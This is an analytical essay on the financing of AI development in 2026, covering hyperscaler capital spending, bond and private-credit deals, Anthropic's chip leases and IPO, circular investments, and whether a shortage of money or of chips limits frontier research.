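Competition for chips is a better argument for displacement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis in which demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The supply of chips is roughly fixed in any given month, so a developer with a sudden rush of customers has to choose between disappointing them and taking chips from its researchers.

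Over a year or more, customers' payments fund more chips than customers use. Anthropic probably spends at least three times as much on research computing as it did in 2025, even though it also serves far more customers. Serving applications can delay particular experiments, but a developer that stopped selling them would soon have far fewer chips for research.

Chip makers have also expanded to meet the demand. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 25 times as much as in the spring of 2023. If applications had failed, researchers would have had fewer competitors for chips, but the supply of chips would have been much smaller.

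### Slower now, faster later

Christiano also thought that keeping useful products off the market would lead people to underestimate AI for longer. Spending would grow slowly until some later event showed them what AI could do, then rise abruptly from a low level. He preferred that the training run for a system that profoundly changes society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, so a week gained early would be worth less than a week lost at the end. He thought these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

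Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million. If budgets grow 3.5 times a year, they reach $10 billion in a little under four years, and researchers and governments see each generation of models along the way. If nobody wants the products, the budget might stay at $100 million for five years, while better chips allow the same money to buy about seven times as much computing. A surprising demonstration could then persuade investors to provide $10 billion almost at once, and the next model would be far more capable than any that people had studied.

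This happened on a smaller scale in 2023. OpenAI had a capable model, but most people didn't know how good it was. Once they found out, Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in a single quarter.

Investors can move $10 billion in a week, but a chip factory takes far longer to build. Manufacturers expanded production because they expected customers for AI. Without commercial demand, far fewer chips would have been available when the surprise came, and part of a late jump in spending would have gone into higher prices. Christiano's argument therefore overstates how much of the lost time developers could make up.

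Time horizons now double almost twice as fast as they did before 2025, so early commercial use has not made progress gradual. Habryka worried that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that they could afford to comply with and smaller competitors could not, which would slow the field and protect the two companies' position.

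Christiano's case is strongest for releasing a model that already exists. By releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI showed people an ability it already had, and hiding that ability would have left them less prepared. The case is weaker for the billions that customers have paid since then, because that money funds the development of abilities that no model has yet.

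## How the data centres and chips are paid for

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. Until recently the largest cloud companies could pay for such projects with cash from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026 their capital spending exceeded that cash, and they now also sell bonds and shares. The developers that rent from them depend on private lenders, guarantees from chip suppliers and, in Anthropic's case, the stock market.

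### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash they spent on property and equipment. Since GPT-4's release, their capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. Capex as a share of cash flow was therefore rising by 38% a year:

1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38

Hyperscalers had spent an average of 40% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure over ten years, according to UBS figures cited in Scenarica's *The Crossover*. At the recent pace, that share would rise from 40% to 100% in a little under three years. Epoch projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on when the trend is taken to start.

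From January to September 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). As expected, capital spending had overtaken operating cash flow, for the first time in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, operating cash flow exceeded capital spending by $143.5 billion.

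The table compares Epoch's projection for each company with its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter. The cash-flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Wang 王, 2026).

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | – |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
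| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Capital expenditure (capex) overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta well ahead of the trend. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose 108% from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Some of the weakness was temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union during the quarter and built up a stock of its TPU chips to sell. But Alphabet would still have had a deficit of $3.9 billion without the fine, and its free cash flow had also been negative in the second quarter.

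A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet uses six years for servers, so buying $6 billion of servers reduces its cash by $6 billion when it pays for them but its profit by only $1 billion a year. All five companies were profitable when Epoch did its analysis.

The companies first freed up money by returning less to their shareholders. They spent $13.6 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. They can't save much more this way. The remaining buybacks, $37 billion of dividends and the $14 billion deficit add up to about $65 billion, which had to come from reserves, borrowing or new shares.

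That gap is likely to grow. Consensus forecasts collected by Vanguard put hyperscaler capex at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. Wang reports that S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in both years and to recover only in 2029.

### Bonds and new shares

A company that sells bonds has to repay the money with interest. If it sells new shares instead, it never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

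The hyperscalers turned to bonds first. They sold $121 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited by Scenarica. Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers and other companies would sell $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Even Microsoft, whose cash from operations still covers its capital spending, priced $25 billion of bonds in October 2026, its first in US dollars since 2017.

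Alphabet has also sold shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Alphabet planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* later put the share sale at $85 billion. That is about 2.5% of Alphabet's market value at the end of October, so the sale diluted existing shareholders only slightly. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $41 billion from shares and debt, more than four times its cash deficit.

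*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, though it has not announced a share sale. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover years of deficits like the third quarter's. For now these companies borrow because they want to build faster than their cash flow allows, and they could stop borrowing by building less.

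### Private credit

Private credit is money that investment funds and insurers lend directly to a borrower instead of buying bonds on a public market. The lenders often finance a single project through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, own the asset and collect rent on it. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders can take the asset.

Meta uses a similar arrangement for data centres in Louisiana and Texas. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), it has committed to invest 20% of their expected $41 billion cost and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors therefore have to supply about $33 billion. Meta will pay for this share as rent over many years, and little of it will appear in Meta's capex during construction. Published capex figures therefore omit some of the construction that hyperscalers have initiated.

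Smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, have no advertising or software business to draw on. In 2026 Nebius sold $5.75 billion of convertible notes, CoreWeave $3.7 billion and Nscale $3.36 billion, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Their contracts are the main thing they can offer lenders. CoreWeave's customers, for example, have agreed to buy $99.4 billion of computing from it.

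### How Anthropic leased $34.5 billion of chips

A new data centre developer has trouble borrowing on good terms because lenders have little evidence of how it would do in a bad year. One solution is for a supplier to guarantee part of the debt, as in an example Epoch AI traced from the buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025.

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the investors. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment delivered to secure it. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backstops $30 billion of the debt.

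If the rent repaid all of the debt evenly over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, it would be roughly $8 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, and about six weeks of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the lease as off-balance-sheet, which means that the debt counts as the vehicle's rather than Anthropic's, although Anthropic still has to pay the rent.

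The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment after a default | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and B investors get only what is left. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 investors are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The next table shows the result for several sale prices, assuming for simplicity that the vehicle still owes the full $34.5 billion.

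| Racks sell for | Loss to B investors | Broadcom pays | Loss to A1 and A2 investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | 0 |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion |

The B investors take the first losses, Broadcom takes the next, and the A investors lose money only if the racks are almost worthless. In practice all the amounts would be smaller, because the vehicle borrows gradually and Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

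The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the interest rates on A2 and B gives a rough value for Broadcom's backstop, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch treats the gap as an upper limit because A2 investors also benefit from being repaid before B. But investors lent only $4.5 billion at 8.5%, and they might have wanted a higher rate to lend several times as much without the backstop.

Broadcom took on the risk because the deal let it sell more hardware. However, the guarantee is most likely to cost it money when its other sales are also falling, because Anthropic would probably default only if demand for AI had fallen sharply. Used chips would sell for little at that point too.

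Project companies at five American sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They lease the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the debt carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch suggests that lenders still worry about construction delays and the limits of the guarantee.

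Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the first deal's rate, that would cost up to $690 billion.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, and owns shares in the developer. In effect it has exchanged chips for shares, so the revenue isn't evidence that anyone wanted the chips enough to buy them with their own money. The exchange may be an excellent trade if the developer succeeds, but the shares are worthless if it fails.

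Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is one of the longest-running cases. Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic was already renting computing power from Amazon's cloud business and paid it about $4 billion from the start of 2024 to September 2025, according to figures from Where's Your Ed At. Amazon's investment was therefore about twice what Anthropic paid it in that period.

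The amounts grew much larger in April 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Inter Capital. Augment puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud at more than $100 billion. Amazon also offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing power, and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. In May, Amazon led a $5 billion part of Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to 虎嗅网, possibly by using that option.

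Anthropic's stock-market listing means Amazon can eventually sell its stake for cash while Anthropic goes on paying Amazon for computing. Amazon's notes are converting into non-voting shares. Under the terms in Anthropic's registration statement, the non-voting stock that its business partners hold generally becomes ordinary voting stock when they sell it to an outside buyer.

虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in xAI, and criticises these deals as a way to turn chip profits into control over the industry. When the same company is supplier, shareholder and sometimes customer, its investment is weak evidence of what an independent investor would pay. Purchases under these deals can also make demand look stronger than it is, which raises the supplier's share price and encourages other companies to build data centres.

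Most of the money Amazon receives for computing now comes from sources other than its own investments in Anthropic. Those investments total about $13 billion, less than 13% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Anthropic's revenue now covers all of its computing costs. Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter, so even if Anthropic had spent its entire computing budget of $9.9 billion there, about four fifths of that revenue would have come from other customers.

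The claim that investors' money inflates demand was much stronger for Anthropic before 2026, when Amazon's investment could have paid for everything Anthropic bought from Amazon. It still partly applies, because customers such as Cursor were spending their own investors' money. It applies more strongly to OpenAI, which spends about twice what it earns. Nvidia's $30 billion investment equals about 60% of OpenAI's planned computing bill for 2026, although OpenAI pays much of that bill to cloud companies that then buy Nvidia's chips.

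### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Demand was stronger than Anthropic had planned for. Less than a week earlier, it had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for at most $64.35 billion, alongside a separate $26 billion placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

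Anthropic may not receive all of the $81 billion, because its October prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. But a listed company can sell new shares whenever there is enough demand, to pension funds and ordinary savers as well as to the few investors able to join a $65 billion private round.

OpenAI has put off its own listing. In June it was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the delay in September and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

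In the meantime OpenAI is raising money privately, and investors have been less willing than it hoped. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The new valuation would still be 47% above March's $852 billion, but $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses at the third quarter's rate.

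### Fixed payments and uncertain revenue

An amendment to Anthropic's filing on 10 November raised its total commitments from the $895.4 billion that Nolan reported to $900.9 billion. The table breaks down the new total by period, on the assumption that Anthropic's figure for the years to 2030 includes the payments due in the first twelve months.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
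| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The largest payments come in the late 2020s, when they average almost three times what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. At the end of June, their contracts committed them to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by use.

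A company becomes insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion and spends $70 billion on computing and $20 billion on everything else, leaving $10 billion. Its revenue then falls by 30%. If it rents computing as needed, its computing bill falls to $49 billion and it has $1 billion left. If the bill is fixed, the developer loses $20 billion a year.

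The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic's money could last. The $132 billion it held at the end of September and all $81 billion from the offering add up to $213 billion. Its costs other than computing and pay in shares were running at about $18 billion a year. The table assumes that revenue moves immediately to the level shown and stays there, and that Anthropic meets every commitment and raises no more money.

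| Annual revenue | Shortfall in first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion (October 2026 rate) | $9 billion | $55 billion | after 2030 |
| $60 billion | $29 billion | $75 billion | early 2030 |
| $40 billion | $49 billion | $95 billion | mid-2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive several years without growth, and its cash would last more than two years even if its revenue halved. But suppliers and lenders can read the same accounts, and well before the cash ran out they would ask for higher rates or payment in advance, once they doubted that Anthropic could meet the payments due in 2029 and 2030. Anthropic could try to rent its spare capacity to other companies, but if the whole market had weakened, those companies would have spare capacity too.

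About $213.8 billion of the total commitments is in arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, according to EconoTimes. The total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for contracts without a fixed price. Anthropic is offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a developer has to order computing power years before it knows what customers will buy. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may not be able to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile, in which growth is slower than in about nine out of ten cases it considers possible. How much protection this gives depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and no developer has yet been through a long fall in demand.

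A default would also hurt the companies that lend to Anthropic or build for it. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, which are buying chips and buildings partly in expectation of that money. Alphabet is especially exposed because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it and guarantees rent on its data centres. Alphabet itself has $924 billion of purchase commitments.

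## Whether a shortage of money will limit capabilities research

A shortage of money has probably not yet slowed research at the leading developers. Anthropic has a large cash reserve but has still been paying high prices for computing at short notice. OpenAI and the smaller cloud companies are more exposed to a shortage, and investors sold AI shares heavily in the autumn. The risk grows towards 2030, when spending would take a large share of the world's output if it kept growing at the present rate.

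### Earlier forecasts of a ceiling

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or increased about 11.5-fold each year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated what continuing that trend would cost at the cloud prices of the time.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run on the trend | Similar cost |
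|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | The whole US economy |

Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

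The earlier trend did break, though growth remained fast. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the earlier trend had continued until xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it would have led to a training run about 900 times as large as Grok 4's. But Lohn and Musser also expected researchers to rely less on computing power and more on better methods and specialised systems. Developers did improve their methods, but they also kept building larger general-purpose models.

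Two weeks after GPT-4's release, Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, replied to William Eden, who had forecast another AI winter on Twitter. An AI winter is a period of several years in which interest and funding dry up, as happened from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Eden argued that AI systems were too unreliable for the most valuable work, that the world would probably get no more than another hundredfold increase in computing power, and that a chatbot's answer cost three to five times as much as a web search. Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, and defined one as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI.

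Grunewald's forecast has held up better than Eden's so far. By Epoch AI's growth rates, the computing power the industry adds each quarter has risen roughly 75-fold since the start of 2023 and is still growing. Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic more than $100 billion a year despite the models' mistakes. However, Grunewald also expected ChatGPT to be profitable within a year or two, and OpenAI as a whole still spends about twice what it earns.

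In the comments on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald acknowledged that his definition covered more than a true winter. Investment in internet companies collapsed after 2000, for example, but people used the internet more every year. AI funding could likewise halve without research stopping.

A third forecast, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they could not know what it would earn. They would pay for a tenfold step, see how the resulting products sold, and then decide about the next. Each tenfold step also adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, so investors have to wait longer for the evidence. Epoch forecast that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2035, instead of about 2030 as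 on the old trend.

OpenAI's spending has since accelerated. The article estimated that the company's computing was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, but its 2026 budget of about $50 billion is triple what it spent in 2025. This doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed for training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two while developers moved chips from other uses.

### What a data centre has to earn

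The owner of a data centre has to recover the cost of building it, with a return for investors, before the equipment is obsolete. The owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and maintenance:

annual cost = *K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) + operating cost

Here *K* is the construction cost, *r* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and *n* is the number of years the data centre lasts. Epoch AI puts *K* at $38 billion for one gigawatt and operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. With a required return of 10% and a life of five years:

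$38 billion × 0.264 + $0.9 billion = $10.9 billion a year

This figure is too high, because a building lasts much longer than a server. Epoch AI's cost model uses separate lifetimes for the two, and its totals imply that about $24 billion goes to servers and networks and about $14 billion to buildings and power connections. The table gives the annual cost if buildings last 20 years. The last two rows are Epoch's own estimates, which use slightly different assumptions.

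| Life of servers | Required return | Annual cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | $7.8 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $8.9 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | $10.3 billion |
| 3 years | Epoch's rate | about $13 billion |
| 7 years | Epoch's rate | about $7 billion |

The revenue an owner needs depends more on how long the chips last than on the cost of borrowing. If better chips make today's obsolete after three years, the owner needs almost twice as much revenue as if today's chips last seven. Construction costs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would raise the 10% figure to about $10.5 billion.

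At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and an internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4, according to Epoch AI. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The next table shows their revenue divided by their capacity. The August capacity figure assumes steady growth towards those forecasts, and the last row assumes that annualised revenue stays at its autumn level of about $130 billion.

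| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Combined capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 3.3 GW | $9 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | about 7.4 GW | $14 billion |
| End of 2026 | $130 billion | about 11 GW | $12 billion |

At the start of the year, revenue was just enough to cover the cost of the data centres, with nothing left for staff. By August it exceeded that cost by more than half. The developers' actual margin is smaller, because they rent most of their capacity and the rent includes the owners' profit. These figures also leave out the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run the developers' models for cloud customers. Epoch thinks this might add about 25% to capacity, which would reduce revenue per gigawatt at the end of 2026 to about $9.5 billion.

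OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. At $8.9 billion per gigawatt, twelve gigawatts would cost about $107 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's present revenue. If its sales don't grow quickly, investors will have to cover a much larger gap than they do now.

The same arithmetic gives a rough revenue target for the whole industry. The five largest cloud companies plan about $755 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If three quarters of that is for AI, as CreditSights estimated, it would pay for about 15 gigawatts of capacity, which would need to bring in about $130 billion a year. In August, the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, according to an Exponential View estimate that Epoch AI cites. One more year of building at the 2026 rate would require that market to grow by about two thirds, although some of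 the chips will earn money from other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

### Why money may not run short soon

Revenue has grown fast enough to make those targets plausible. Epoch AI expects that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt current ones. Lenders could then recover much of their money without further progress in research.

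Lenders were also willing to back Anthropic before its revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Its best evidence is the part of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom does not guarantee. But that evidence comes from one developer in a rising market, and most of the other lenders had a guarantee from Broadcom or Google, neither of which can guarantee every project.

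Chip makers also have money to invest, because cloud companies' spending has increased their free cash flow (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). But investing part of it in their customers only postpones a shortage of money if the customers' own sales disappoint.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, used the cloud companies' spending to infer how much they expect AI to earn. In the simplest version of their model, a company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to pay for itself. The amount of capital it wants is:

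*K** = *z* × (*α*Ω ÷ (*r* + *δ*))^(1 ÷ (1 − *α*))

Here *z* is productivity, *α* is capital's share of output, *r* is the required return and *δ* is the rate at which equipment loses value. Ω is larger when the company sees a chance of another jump in productivity. The desired stock of capital is proportional to *z*, so a surge in investment implies that companies see a similar jump in productivity. The five companies spent $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They find that this increase in spending makes sense if AI makes the sector about 2.7 times as productive. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030.

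These results measure the companies' confidence, but executives in a bubble would invest just as heavily. The model also assumes that companies can always raise the money they want, so it can't predict whether they will. The paper warns that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in proportion to their spending.

### When the leading developers run out of room

The most serious argument that growth will slow is that the world's supply of computing is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, and they can't do this forever. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The shares assume a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents.

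| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

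The total share would be about half if chips took six months rather than three to go from sale to use, because fewer of the world's chips would have been running.

In May 2026 Epoch AI gave an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power. Their computing power quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year.

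| Year | World computing | The two developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% in the sixth year. If the other leading developers grow as fast, the five developers' combined share would go from 38% to 100% in less than three and a half years. Supply may also be growing more slowly than in the example, since Epoch AI found in November that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

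In practice, growth would slow well before any developer had all the chips, because other users would bid for them. After that, developers could quadruple their computing each year only if the whole industry did. Chips give about 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, so capital expenditure would have to grow by:

4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7 times a year

Spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and about $19 trillion in 2030, well over half the size of the present US economy. Epoch argues this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

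AI investment is already unusually large. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' planned spending for 2026 at 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications at the peak of its late-1990s boom. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the cloud companies also build abroad.

The rising cost of single training runs leads to a similar limit. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes an argument that, if past trends continue, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $500 billion, more than technology companies could afford. If Grok 4 cost between $430 million and $870 million and costs grow 3.5 times a year, the largest run would cost $230 billion to $460 billion by then. The person quoted expects progress to taper off unless AI has begun to automate much of the economy by the end of the decade.

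Both arguments apply even if investors remain confident, because investors would eventually be unable to multiply their spending every year. But by these calculations, money could remain available for several years, and AI might raise economic growth enough in that time to postpone the limit.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The first real test of investors' patience came in October. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* reported that they were selling shares in chip makers and other technology companies because of the debt used to fund data centres. On 5 November the Philadelphia index of chip makers' shares fell by as much as 11.2% during the day and Nvidia by 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the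 Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 4% on 25 November. Nvidia fell another 7.36% on 4 December as investors questioned whether AI companies could earn enough to cover their infrastructure costs, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*.

A fall in a company's share price does not reduce the cash it already has, but it makes raising new money more expensive. The company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may take the fall as a warning.

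The price of insurance against default measures lenders' confidence more directly. A credit default swap pays the holder if a borrower fails to repay, and its yearly price, or spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. The spread on CoreWeave's debt reached a record on 5 November. CoreWeave relies on borrowing, so higher interest rates reduce the number of projects it can afford.

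Part of the November fall in AI stocks had a political cause. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that it followed midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Investors who sell because they expect fewer building permits are reacting to a shortage of sites, even if the result looks like a shortage of money.

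OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November is a more specific warning. Its annualised revenue had tripled over the year to August, and two more months at that pace would have added about $10 billion. Two months is a short time, but OpenAI has also lowered its fundraising target. But investors had not abandoned all AI companies, since Anthropic went public during the sell-off at a higher price than it had planned.

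AI investment could also raise borrowing costs without any panic. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the uncertainty that AI creates raises the interest rate on safe assets by about half a percentage point, and the extra return investors demand from shares by about 3 points. If the required return on a data centre rose by the same total, from 10% to 13.5%, its annual cost would rise from $8.9 billion to $9.9 billion per gigawatt. In the formula for desired capital, with illustrative values of one third for *α* and 20% for *δ*, this increase would reduce the amount of equipment companies want by about 15%. That would be a large cut in one year's orders, but the industry would still be far larger than it was in 2024.

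### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

A developer faces a financing constraint when it could use more computing that someone has to sell, but can't raise the money on acceptable terms. If there aren't enough chips, electricity or buildings, more money mainly raises their price. Both kinds of shortage slow research, and news reports often describe them in the same way, but they should have opposite effects on prices.

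Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips to rent. If developers lose their funding, some of the chips sit idle and the company lowers its price. If developers have plenty of money and need 150,000 chips, they bid the price up and some developers go without. The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of data.

| What to measure | If money is short | If chips or power are short |
|---|---|---|
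| Rental price of existing chips | falls | rises |
| Idle or unsold capacity | grows | almost none |
| Suppliers' waiting lists | shorten as buyers cancel | lengthen |
| Interest rates for AI borrowers compared with others | rise | change little |
| Developers' cash reserves | shrink | can pile up |

Most of the available evidence for 2026 points to a shortage of computing rather than of money. In April Axios reported that the industry still could not buy enough computing to meet demand, even at record levels of spending. By May the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. In November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as greater than supply. Anthropic has a large cash reserve but uses expensive short-term computing, which is what a physical shortage would produce.

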